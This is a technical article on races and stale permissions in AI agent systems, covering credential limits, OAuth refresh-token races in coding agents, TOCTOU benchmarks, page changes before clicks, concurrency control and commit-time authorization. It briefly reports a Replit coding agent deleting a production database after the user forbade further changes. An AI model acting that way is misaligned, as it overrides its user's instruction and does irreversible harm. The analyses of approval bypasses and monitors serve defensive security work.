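The last bound holds because the issuer gives the agent a credential for only *n* uses. If the agent has made *k* calls with it when the issuer withdraws the permission, it can make at most *n* − *k* more before it has to request a new credential, and the issuer will refuse. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but gets no extra calls. This requires one renewal for every *n* calls, so renewals equal 2% of calls when *n* is 50 and 10% when it is 10.

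### How much the model shows

The 120-fold drop, from 6,000 calls to 50, comes mainly from the numbers that Parakhin chose. At 100 calls a tick, an agent uses up 50 calls in half a tick. A token that expired after half a tick would also allow 50 calls and need just as many renewals. A credential with 6,000 uses would be no better than the 60-tick token.

The methods differ when the agent's speed changes. If the agent starts making 1,000 calls a tick, the half-tick token lets through 500 and the 50-use credential still lets through 50. The fixed use limit helps an owner who doesn't know how fast an agent will act, or who fears that a fault or an intruder will speed it up.

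For a slow agent, a time limit works better than a limit on uses. An agent that makes one call a day could use a 50-call credential for seven weeks after the withdrawal. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second shouldn't hold credentials limited by time, but an issuer can easily apply both limits. If a credential ends after *n* uses or *t* seconds, whichever comes first, an agent making *v* calls a second can make at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *t* calls.

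In Parakhin's banking scenario, limiting a credential by time and limiting it by number of uses gave similar average results when agents worked at a steady pace. Each agent in a chain of three acted in about half of the ticks, so a credential with 60 uses lasted about as long as a token that expired after 120 ticks. The agents made an average of 29.9 unauthorized calls with the token and 32.3 with the 60-use credential, but results with the 60-use credential varied far more from run to run. Sending notices worked best, with an average of 14.9 unauthorized calls.

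The simulation confirms the formulas because it calculates much the same thing. In the banking scenario, the tokens have 20 ticks left when the issuer withdraws the permission. Three agents that each act in half of those ticks make 30 calls, which nearly matches the reported 29.9. In the scenario with 100 calls a tick, nothing is random, so all ten runs gave identical results. One supposed match between formula and simulation depends on a changed input. The scenario lists a network delay of 5 ticks, but the calculation for interval checks uses 1. With 5, the formula gives 2,800 instead of 2,400.

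A third scenario yields a 184-fold improvement over expiry because the tokens last 3,000 ticks and the simulation stops after 300, so none of them can expire. A longer simulation would have produced an even larger ratio. In this scenario, checking every ten ticks allowed 10.8 unauthorized calls, compared with 16.0 when the number of uses was limited. These results don't make the formulas wrong, but the simulation is weak evidence of how real services would perform.

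### What a limit on uses leaves open

The bound of *n* applies to each credential separately, as Parakhin acknowledges, so *m* agents under the same grant can make up to *m* × *n* calls after the withdrawal. Claude Code runs at most 20 sub-agents at once by default. With 50 uses each, they could make up to 1,000 calls.

The owner could instead let all the agents draw on one allowance of 50 uses. Every service that accepts the credential would then have to update a shared counter atomically before each call. But a service that contacts a central counter at every call could also check there whether the grant is still valid, so the limit on uses would no longer save any traffic. Dividing the 50 uses among the agents avoids the shared counter, but with 20 agents, each would have to renew after two or three calls.

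The bound also depends on the withdrawal reaching the issuer before the agent requests a renewal. Parakhin assumes that the issuer's records are more up to date than the agents' copies. The Google trials show that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a withdrawal took 16 minutes to reach the servers that renew credentials. An agent making 100 calls a second would renew its 50-use credential twice a second, or 1,920 times in all, and make 96,000 unauthorized calls, as many as it could have made in that time with no limit on uses.

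A count also treats all calls alike, though 50 bank transfers can do far more harm than 50 catalogue searches. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging calls within its allowance, and leaves the problem open. Issuers could set *n* separately for each kind of action, allowing a single use for the most serious ones. An agent would then need a fresh permission for every payment, which is close to having its owner check each payment at the commit point.

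Parakhin presents one real case as an example of the problem, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. But the paper doesn't identify any revoked credential that the agent kept using, and its only source for the case is a web page by Oso, a company that sells authorization software. According to press accounts from July 2025, the user had told the agent to make no further changes, but the agent still had working access to the database. If that is right, the permission wasn't stale. The user had forbidden the action in the conversation, but nothing at the database enforced the ban. Faster revocation wouldn't have helped unless someone had first revoked the access, and a limit of 50 uses wouldn't have helped either, since one command can be enough to delete a database.

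## Several agent sessions renewing one login

Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent can keep using a permission after it is withdrawn, but the agent has to keep renewing them. If several sessions share a login and renew it at the same time, the server may log them all out, even though nobody withdrew their permission.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth logins often use two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the short-lived access token with each request to a service. The refresh token lasts much longer (Duende Software, 2024), and the agent sends it only to the issuer's authorization server, which returns a new access token.

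A stolen refresh token is therefore more useful to a thief than a stolen access token. Many issuers protect refresh tokens by rotation, which makes each one work only once. At every renewal, the server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and cancels the old one. If the old refresh token turns up again, two parties may hold copies, and one of them may be a thief. The server can't tell which, so it revokes the newest refresh token too, according to the 2025 security guidance from the IETF, which publishes internet standards. Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation* uses the term "token family" for all the refresh tokens descended from one login, and Auth0 cancels the whole family in this case.

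This works whether the thief or the owner renews first, but only if both renew. If the owner has stopped using the login, a thief can continue undetected. In Auth0's example, cancelling the family also doesn't revoke existing access tokens, so the last one works until it expires.

### How two honest sessions lock each other out

Suppose the chair worker and the desk worker from the $500 example share a login with the supplier. Access tokens last an hour, and both workers hold the same refresh token, R1.

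1. **10:00:00.** The access token expires, and both workers prepare to renew it.
2. **10:00:01.** The chair worker sends R1. The server cancels R1 and returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2.
3. **10:00:02.** The desk worker sends R1 too. The server treats this as theft, refuses the request and cancels R2.
4. **11:00:01.** The chair worker's access token expires. It sends R2, and the server refuses. Somebody has to log in again.

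This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because R1 was valid when the desk worker read it but not when the worker sent it. The chair worker fails an hour after the mistake, which makes the cause hard to find. Agents working overnight may stop until somebody logs in the next morning.

Issuers differ in how they handle simultaneous renewals. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026), a post from a company that sells software for managing logins, compares several:

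| Issuer | What happens at renewal | Risk when two sessions renew at once |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Often returns no new refresh token | Usually just several valid access tokens |
| Slack, with rotation on | Replaces the refresh token | The second renewal can look like theft |
| Okta | Replaces it, with a 30-second grace period by default | A second renewal within the period gets the same replacement |
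| Auth0 | Replaces it, with an adjustable grace period | Reuse after the period cancels the family |

### Reports from coding agents

The best-documented case is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Copies of Codex on one computer can share a login saved in a file. Users kept getting a message that their refresh token had already been used and that they should sign in again. In February 2026, OpenAI's engineers fixed two faults behind it, described in *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server (#11802)*. The main agent loop already reloaded the saved login before renewing it, in case another copy had renewed it first, but the interface that other applications use to run Codex did not. The engineers made that interface follow the same steps.

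Reloading makes the race less likely, but two copies can still reload at the same moment, read the same old token and both send it. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, a guide to running Codex in automated build and test jobs, tells users not to share the login file between concurrent jobs or machines. Codex renews a login when the last renewal is more than about eight days old. Renewals are therefore infrequent, but jobs that start from the same old file will all try to renew the login.

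Anthropic's Claude Code has drawn similar reports. Mercer's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* describes issue 85236, which concerns connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. Several Claude Code processes started within seconds of one another. One renewed the login, another got an invalid-token error, and afterwards every session needed a new login. The issue was still open when Mercer wrote about it.

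Other reports concern the Claude account itself. SynapseAI, a website that republishes bug reports, has a copy of issue 24317, in which a user blames having to log in repeatedly on sessions renewing the same token. The user's only remedies were to close sessions or switch to an API key, which is billed separately from the subscription. In *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns*, also on SynapseAI, starting three or four sub-agents sometimes logged out the session that had started them. That user then limited the number to three and started them 30 seconds apart. Both diagnoses come from the users, not from Anthropic.

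Some login errors among concurrent agents are much milder than the loss of a token family. SynapseAI's *Concurrent sub-agents trigger “Not logged in” errors when ~/.claude/.credentials.json is absent* describes Claude Code sub-agents on a Mac that briefly got these errors although their token was valid. The session recovered within two minutes without a new login. The suggested fix was to create the missing credentials file.

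The race can also happen inside a single program. Users of the TypeScript library for MCP have reported that two parallel requests can find the access token expired and both send the same refresh token. With services that rotate tokens, such as Atlassian and Asana, this can break the connection until the user logs in again.

A May 2026 forum post about Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, is weaker evidence. In *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a user with about four windows open had to log in to at least one service again every day. Logging in through one window didn't help the others. Someone replied that changes made between 11 and 13 May had fixed the bug, but didn't say whether simultaneous renewals had caused it. The windows may instead have kept separate copies of the login.

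Bug reports show that this fault exists but not how common it is, because people rarely report successful renewals and several reports may describe the same bug. SynapseAI's *RFC* reproduces a user's claim that the problem affects everyone who runs concurrent Claude Code sessions on a Mac. The user lists seven related issues, which is far too little evidence for a claim about everyone.

### When one code produces two logins

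A server can also make the opposite mistake and accept a single-use credential twice. When a user approves an OAuth connection, the server gives the program an authorization code, which the program exchanges for its first tokens. The code should work once. But better-auth, an open-source library that developers use to add logins to their services, looked the code up in one step and deleted it in another. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* reproduces the security advisory of July 2026, which explains the fault:

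1. Request A looks up the code and finds it.
2. Request B looks up the code and finds it too.
3. Both requests delete the code. The second deletion removes nothing, but the software doesn't notice.
4. Each request gets its own access token and refresh token.

The server has created two connections from the user's single approval. Each has its own refresh token, so later renewals don't look like reuse, and cancelling one connection's family of tokens may not stop the other. The library's developers found 20 other places in the code that look up a record and then delete it in the same way. A system that handles payment confirmations this way could accept the same confirmation twice.

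Version 1.6.11 fixes this with an atomic operation that deletes the code and returns its contents. Only the first request gets the contents, so the server refuses the second. The advisory also describes workarounds, such as a proxy that forwards requests with the same code one at a time, but warns that none fully removes the vulnerability.

NVD's *CVE-2026-53518 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists GitHub's severity score of 7.6 out of 10, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-53518* recorded no known exploitation as of 15 July 2026. An attacker would often need more than the code, because both requests still had to pass PKCE, which checks that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the login.

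The same library had a similar flaw in its renewals, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53517* (2026). The server checked whether a refresh token had been cancelled before cancelling it in a later step, so two simultaneous requests could both pass the check and get separate new refresh tokens. Theft detection was triggered only by a token that was already cancelled, so it missed this. According to Corgea's *Better Auth*, this can happen by accident, for example when browser tabs share a token or a phone retries after a network failure, or when a thief deliberately sends two requests at once.

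This flaw let two legitimate sessions that shared a token both stay logged in. An atomic check stops a thief from getting a second chain of tokens, but it also makes one of those sessions fail. Developers who fix the server therefore also need to handle sessions that share a token.

### What each repair costs

A program can lock the renewal so that one session renews the login while the others wait. Each waiting session must then reread the saved login and use the new token. The server can still treat reuse of an old token as a sign of theft, and the wait is usually short. Locking is easy within one program but harder across several machines, which need a shared lock and a shared token store.

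A lock is not enough to prevent renewal failures if a session keeps its own copy of the old token. SAM's *The Rotating Token Race* describes this failure on a platform that manages coding agents. A lock made two Codex sessions renew one at a time. A minute after the first session replaced the token, the second tried to renew with the old one. The platform treated this as possible theft and returned an access token without a refresh token, which made Codex crash.

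Locks can also expire too early. A shared lock usually has a time limit so that a crashed program can't block the others forever. WorkOS points out that a program can pause for longer than the limit, then carry on renewing after another program has taken the lock. It recommends numbering each version of the saved login and accepting a new token only if the number hasn't changed since the program read it. This stops a slow program from overwriting a newer token, but that program may already have sent the old token to the issuer and triggered its check for reused tokens. WorkOS also recommends renewing after about 75% of the token's life, at slightly random times, to make collisions rarer.

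The issuer can allow a grace period, during which it still accepts the old refresh token after replacing it. This lets slow sessions keep working, as well as a program that never received its new token because the reply was lost. However, a thief with the old token can also use it during that time without triggering the issuer's theft detection. At Okta, the thief would get the same replacement token as the owner. Okta could still detect the theft later if the two used that replacement more than 30 seconds apart.

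SAM's platform adopted a five-minute grace period. The code in the post returns the current refresh token to anyone who presents a recently replaced one, so a thief who can reach the platform's renewal service could keep renewing after the five minutes end. After the grace period, the code still returns an access token. The post nevertheless describes the security risk as low, on the grounds that a thief would get only an access token.

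The issuer can instead keep the old token valid until somebody uses the new one. A contributor to *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, a 2020 IETF mailing list discussion, recommends this to teams that build authorization servers. It solves lost replies without a fixed time limit, but usually leaves two refresh tokens valid at once. A session can also still be locked out if it holds the old token when a concurrent session uses the new one.

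**A separate credential for each instance.** If every agent instance has its own login, no two instances send the same refresh token, and the owner can cancel one without stopping the rest. The theft alarm works as intended, because another instance can no longer set it off by reusing a token. But somebody has to approve each login, which is reasonable for three build servers but hardly for 20 sub-agents that each run for a few minutes. If the issuer supports it, a program could obtain the separate credentials automatically from one main login. The service must still count all spending against the original grant.

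An issuer can also bind a refresh token to a cryptographic key held by one instance, so that a thief needs both the token and the key. The IETF accepts this as an alternative to rotation for programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as apps on a user's computer. The token can then stay the same across renewals, so simultaneous renewals do no harm. But developers have to manage the keys, and copying the key along with the token to every instance would remove much of the protection.

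Some specialists think rotation is a mistake wherever better protection exists. Lodderstedt, a co-author of the IETF guidance, took this position in the mailing-list discussion. Tonge's *Refresh token clause readability* opened a similar debate about FAPI, a security standard used in banking. A draft note there discouraged rotation for programs that can prove their identity with a secret, because it gave them no security benefit and could cause significant operational problems. One participant said Australia's scheme didn't allow rotation. The argument is weaker for a coding agent on a laptop, which may have no such secret and may keep its tokens in an ordinary file.

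**Atomic delete-and-return** is a repair that adds very little work for authorization codes, because the server already reads and deletes the code and now does both in one step. If the reply gets lost, though, the code is gone and the user has to start the login again.

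## Records and web pages that change between an agent's check and its action

An agent with a working login and a current permission can still act on an outdated fact. In the $500 example, the chair's price rose from $200 to $260 while the worker compared reviews, and the worker paid a price it had never checked. Databases have had ways to handle this kind of race for decades, but their designers assumed a gap of milliseconds between check and action, whereas an agent's model may run for several seconds.

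### A first benchmark

In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong carried out the first study of such races in agents built on language models. Almost a year later, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only one other paper on the subject.

TOCTOU-Bench takes its tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which agents handle bank accounts, chat messages, travel bookings and office files. A race needs a check and a later action, so the researchers dropped tasks with a single tool call and kept 66. They went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and marked 56 tasks as vulnerable because an early call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. They didn't change any data while the agents worked, so this count of tasks where a race could occur doesn't measure how often one would do harm.

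Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o. In the first, a model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53. They suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave much room for rewriting. Some tasks also require the agent to check first and act later. For example, an agent can't pay the amount on an invoice without reading the invoice.

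The second defence was a monitor that would stop the agent when it was about to complete a pair of tool calls that could form a check and a use. GPT-4o identified these pairs by looking at the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the plans the agent made. The people labelling the tasks had also considered what the user wanted, which isn't in the tool descriptions.

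The third defence fused two tools into one, so that the second call followed the first without waiting for the model. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But the model can no longer use the first result to decide on the second call. If the action depends on that result, the developer has to build the rule into the fused tool, for example "order the chair if it costs $200 or less".

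Another program can still change a record during the fused tools' 0.07-second gap between check and action, although Lilienthal and Hong call these tools atomic. Suppose a colleague edits a record about once a minute, at random moments. An edit would fall into a 1.70-second gap in about 28 of 1,000 actions, and into a 0.07-second gap in about one. A single user might never notice, but a company whose agents take 100,000 such actions a day would have more than 100 collisions a day even with the shorter gap.

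Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often agents made unsafe writes to a real database, with and without a separate check just before the write. In one test, sixteen other programs changed records at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds, and 66% of attempts without a check were unsafe. The check reduced unsafe writes to 0.2% or less in all tests with randomly timed changes. But when the researchers forced each change to land between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without the check.

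With all three of Lilienthal and Hong's defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a fall from eight tasks to five, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear why only 12% of runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. Lilienthal and Hong may have counted only the runs the monitor flagged, which would fit the numbers because 14% of 55 plans is about eight. In that case, the monitor flagged fewer runs, but most vulnerable runs went uncounted both with and without the defences.

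### Pages that change before the click

A web page keeps running while a browser agent decides what to click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and action for a desktop agent using Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

In March 2026, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on pages that change during this gap. They built nine test pages that changed on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real websites, including the home pages of eBay and Amazon. The changes were of three kinds:

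- **Layout.** A pop-up covers the button the agent wants, or a rotating advertisement moves on to the next product.
- **Data.** A ticket costs $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks, though the user set a limit of $600. The "buy" button looks the same throughout.
- **Expiry.** A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it. An agent that always thinks for longer than the password lasts can keep retrying forever.

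All ten agents failed all nine cases involving changed data or expiry. In the five layout cases, seven agents failed every time because they clicked a position on the screen, and the click landed on whatever had moved there. One of the seven, Midscene, read the page's underlying structure but still clicked by position. The other three agents passed all five layout cases because they selected a named element of the page. If that element had gone, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else.

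The researchers timed the changes on their own pages, so these results show what happens when a change comes at a bad moment but don't measure how often that happens. Some of the real-world cases were also very strict. An agent asked for Apple's current share price failed if the price had moved by the time it answered. The page updated every few seconds, so a person reading the price out over the telephone could also fail.

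Jiang and colleagues then added a check just before each action. While the model generates its next action, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. If the record is empty when the agent is ready to act, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user. In tests of 14 cases, each run ten times on an agent from OpenAI's sample code, the check reduced the number of cases with at least one failure from 14 to zero. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Instructing the agent to watch for page updates had no measurable effect.

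A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. The researchers tried to change the page during that gap and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one timing strategy and 3 of 1,000 with another.

A cancelled action counts as a success for the defence, though the user's task is unfinished. On a page whose prices refresh every few seconds, an agent that thinks for ten seconds might never get to act. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can stop the agent, but they don't report how often this happened.

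The check is also limited to what the browser can observe. Xu found that comparing screenshots misses changes that leave no visible trace. The browser's own record catches more, but not a price that has changed on the seller's server and not yet on the page. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent submit an action with a condition, and refuse the action if the condition no longer holds. For a purchase, the seller's server is a better place to check the condition, because it is the enforcement point and has the current price. If it receives "buy this ticket for at most $600" and compares the price and takes the payment in one atomic step, the price can't change between the two.

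### Two agents and one order

A service that stores records can coordinate the agents that edit them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, using orders in a simulated shop. One agent tries to cancel an order while another tries to change its delivery address. Each reads the order, thinks, and writes its change. If both read the order before either writes, the order can end up both cancelled and redirected.

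Locking the order during each call stops two calls from accessing it at the same moment, but another agent can still change it between calls. The first agent locks the order to read it, releases the lock while it thinks, and locks the order again to write.

**A lock for the whole workflow** closes that gap. The agent holds it from its first read to its last write while everyone else waits.

**Optimistic concurrency** leaves a record unlocked while the agent decides what to do. Each record has a version number, as saved logins do, that goes up with every write. If the number has changed since the agent read the record, the service refuses the agent's write, and the agent has to read the record again and reconsider. *S-Bus* notes that the web has had a standard way to make conditional requests like this since 1999.

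**Delayed commit** is the method of Atomix, a layer of software between agents and their tools. It works in these steps:

1. Atomix gives each agent's group of calls a number, which fixes its place in the order of completion.
2. It notes the version of every record the agent reads.
3. It carries out changes that it can undo and holds back those it can't, such as sending an email.
4. When the agent has finished, Atomix waits until all groups with lower numbers that touch the same records have finished too.
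5. It compares the versions the agent read with the current ones. If they match, it releases the held effects and makes the changes final. If not, it undoes the work and the agent tries again with current data.

The main test used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, for the reasoning between reading and writing. The waiting times in the table come from a version that replaced the model with a short artificial pause. In that version, each agent had its own order and no agent needed to wait.

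| Method | Violations per run, 4 / 8 agents | Refused writes per run, 4 / 8 agents | Average wait on separate orders, 4 / 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 3 / 7 | None | None |
| Lock for each call | 3 / 7 | None | None |
| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 / 0 | None | 45 / 105 milliseconds |
| Optimistic concurrency | 0 / 0 | 3 / 7 | None |
| Atomix | 0 / 0 | None reported | None |

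When four agents read the same version of an order, the first write is sound and the other three rely on an outdated reading, which explains the three violations with four agents and seven with eight. Locking each call did not change these counts, but optimistic concurrency refused the outdated writes. Where 100 runs produced no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

### What coordination costs

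A workflow lock limits parallel work. The lock in this experiment covered every order, so agents waited even when their orders were unrelated. In a similar setup with one lock for everything, the average wait reached 2.4 seconds per task with 64 agents. A separate lock for each order would prevent waits between unrelated orders, but agents that need the same order would still queue. If each spends ten seconds on reasoning while holding the lock, the fourth in line waits half a minute.

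Optimistic concurrency makes agents repeat model work when their writes are refused. Suppose four agents want to change one order, and all the refused agents start again together. The service accepts one write per round, so the agents make 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 attempts to complete four changes. Eight agents would need 36 attempts. An ordinary program can repeat a write with very little computation, but an agent may have to redo all its reasoning.

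Atomix doesn't avoid these problems as fully as the table suggests. It restarts agents whose readings are out of date, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't report how many restarts it needed or how much extra work they caused. In another of their tests, with injected faults and a real model, agents still waited 635 milliseconds per run under Atomix, compared with 1,651 under a workflow lock. When the researchers removed Atomix's version check, violations in the artificial-pause test rose from zero to 4.87 per run, almost as many as with no coordination.

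A more distinctive benefit of Atomix is that it holds back irreversible effects. In 500 tests, an agent prepared a message that should not go out, for instance because the agent's plan had become outdated. Atomix released none of these messages. A system that acted first and tried to undo the damage afterwards let 400 through, since it can't unsend an email.

Atomix protects only the calls that pass through it, so a human clerk who edits an order directly can still cause a conflict. Developers must also declare which records each tool touches. When the researchers made these declarations too narrow, 66 violations occurred in 200 trials. An agent that hangs can block others waiting for the same record until someone intervenes or a time limit expires.

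Lyu and colleagues paired two agents on ten longer tasks chosen to conflict, and compared each coordination method with running the agents one after the other. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locks held to the end of the task made most trials correct, but took only about 4% less time than running the agents in turn. Agents tend to read widely before they start, and every read takes a lock that other agents can share as long as nobody writes. When each agent then needs to change something the other has read, neither can continue. These deadlocks occurred an average of 0.81 times per trial, and each time one agent had to undo its work and start again. Optimistic concurrency was about 7% slower than running the agents in turn and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge for.

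In one of the ten tasks, one agent copied a faulty version in a cluster while another repaired it. The two agents took 50.2 seconds when run in turn, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with optimistic concurrency, which discarded 32 seconds of work because one value had changed. Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead notified the copying agent of the change. That agent corrected the version in its copy and kept everything else, and the run took 32.8 seconds. Across the ten tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running agents in turn and used 15% more tokens, but its results depend on the model recognising which changes matter. It also can't undo a payment or an external email, so it delays such actions until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

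Refusing a write early wastes less work than refusing it late. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for agents that program together in one shared folder. STORM refuses an agent's write if the target file, or any other file the agent has read, has changed since the agent read it. It then gives the agent the file's current content and a list of what changed, and briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

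With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM's agents passed an average of 82.5% of the tests in each project. Agents that worked on separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, a single agent had the higher average, 75.3% to STORM's 70.5%, but STORM passed more tests in total because it did better on large projects. With all three models tested, a single agent cost less relative to its score.

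### When a new version doesn't matter

Version checks reject some writes that would have been harmless. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to issue a refund of 80. If the agent's refund limit changes to 90, the refund is still allowed, but if the limit changes to 50, the refund is not. Both changes produce a new version number, so a version check would reject the refund in either case.

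Zheng and colleagues tested version checks on sixteen kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, in a PostgreSQL database. The checks blocked every unsafe write in their main set of cases, but also blocked 80% of the writes where the intervening change was harmless. The researchers chose the mix of changes themselves, so the rate elsewhere could be very different. They also tried a conditional write, which checks the relevant facts in the same database statement that performs the write. For a refund, the statement would be "issue 80 if the limit is at least 80 and nobody has issued it yet". Conditional writes blocked all the unsafe writes and none of the harmless ones.

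A conditional write protects only against hazards the developer thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five further hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and the conditions stopped none of them. A version check caught the three that changed the record itself. It missed the two recorded elsewhere: an exhausted quota and a new job that depended on a file the agent was about to delete. It would also miss an approval withdrawn while the record stayed the same.

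Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. The researchers told the database to delete the file only if no job depended on it. This worked when the new job was already on record, but when the database was recording the job at the same moment, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. The deletion was blocked only when the programs adding the job and deleting the file both had to lock the file's record first. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion, far less than the delay from holding a lock while a model generates its output.

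A check at the moment of writing also can't catch stale reads by agents that never write. In a pilot described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it. A second agent read the first version, decided what to do, and passed its decision on to others. Because the second agent changed no record, the system never checked whether the version it had read was current. This happened in 3% of the sessions.

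The software that served the read should supply the version number. Some systems let the model write it into the request instead. In 43.7% of its proposals in Zheng and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version, so the outdated write went through, which made 14.7% of the model's decisions unsafe. None of its decisions were unsafe when the software supplied the number it had recorded at the read.

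An agent may also retry after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on refusals where no retry was safe. When the notice reported only a version change and included an outdated copy of the record, the models retried after 48.2% of refusals. When it gave the current state and reported that a condition had failed, they retried after 5.2%, or 1.6% if it also named the condition.

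## Approvals withdrawn or changed before the agent acts

Version checks and conditional writes help an agent avoid acting on an outdated record. But the agent also needs someone's permission, which can end while the record stays the same, or may never have covered the agent's action. By October 2026, Santos-Grueiro had collected 17 published security advisories about such faults. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its owner's machines, two concern Cursor, and two concern Claude Code. The vendors have fixed the faults reported in all 17.

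### Seventeen faults in agent products

In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One example is OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities. An OpenClaw owner can connect several machines and approve a command for one of them. The approval didn't record which machine it was for, so someone could reuse it to run the command on another. For example, a command approved to delete old files on a test machine could be run on the main server. The fix stores the machine's identity with the approval and refuses the command on any other machine. In two other cases, the approval dialog hid some of the command's arguments, so the agent ran more than the user had seen.

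In the other five cases, the approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it changed. NVD's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail* describes how OpenClaw queued actions for a machine and delivered them without checking the current rules. If the owner tightened the rules while an action was waiting, the action could still run.

Another of the five let someone rewrite a script after the user had approved it. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 7 March 2026 that tied approvals to the script's contents. According to the GitLab Advisory Database, a review the next day found that the fix didn't protect scripts run with Bun or Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The complete fix followed on 9 March.

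Rechecking the approval and the facts behind it just before execution would stop the five stale approvals. Stopping the other 12 would also require the approval to record the machine, the arguments and whatever else determines the effect.

The collection doesn't show how common these faults are, because most cases come from one product and Santos-Grueiro counted only faults that vendors had fixed. The faults also differ in severity, with the queue fault scoring 2.3 out of 10 and the reusable machine approval 6.9.

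Some software for building agents leaves the same gap. In the versions that Santos-Grueiro examined in October 2026, neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands development kit rereads the approval or any outside facts before running an approved call. OpenAI's Agents SDK does look up the decision when the tool runs, and ties it to the specific call and its arguments.

### A revoked approval and an unchanged file

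Suppose an agent is about to deploy a new version of a program, and its only approval comes from the release manager. The manager revokes the approval before the agent sends its request. The deployment service compares version numbers and finds that the program file, the target server and the specification have not changed since the agent last read them, so it deploys the program and reports success.

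The version check correctly found that the file had not changed. But the approval had changed, and the check did not cover it because a separate service stores it.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, explain why this is a newer problem for agents. The person who approved a code change on GitHub usually also held the login that carried it out. Now the agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can go ahead without the approval. An audit log doesn't prevent this. The entry "Alice approved" doesn't identify the file, steps or version of the rules her approval covered.

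### Five conditions at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. When an effect becomes lasting, at least one complete and current justification must support exactly that effect. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | Condition at the commit point | In the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to give permission has given it and not withdrawn it | The release manager's approval still stands |
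| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The file is the version the manager reviewed |
| Finished dependencies | All required earlier steps are complete | The tests have passed |
| Exact binding | The request matches the approved target, operation and content | The agent sends that file to that server |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of work behind the request | The worker making the request is still on the job |

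Every policy must require a live grant and an exact binding. Whether it must also require the other three parts depends on the kind of effect. The deployment fails because it has no live grant. OpenClaw's rewritten script fails the premises requirement, and the approval reused on another machine fails the binding requirement.

A user who grants a standing permission such as "Allow always" doesn't approve each command separately, so the approval service has to record what the permission covers and derive a grant from it for each exact command.

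One failed justification doesn't cancel another. If two managers have each approved the deployment and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough. A company that wants both approvals can make the second a required part of each justification.

### Why the parts must belong together

It isn't enough for the service to find some valid statement for each part. Santos-Grueiro shows this with an agent that wants to change the status of a support ticket:

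1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. A manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then revokes it.
4. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| Justification | Grant | Ticket version | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | 7, out of date | No |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | 8, current | No |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Live | 8, current | Only if the service checks each part separately |

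A service that checks the grant and the ticket version separately finds that the grant is live and the version is current, so it allows the change. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but no live approval covers version 8 of the ticket. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling.

Commit-time authorization requires a single justification in which every part is valid (∃ justification ∀ part), but the faulty check reverses the quantifiers and requires only that each part have some valid statement (∀ part ∃ statement).

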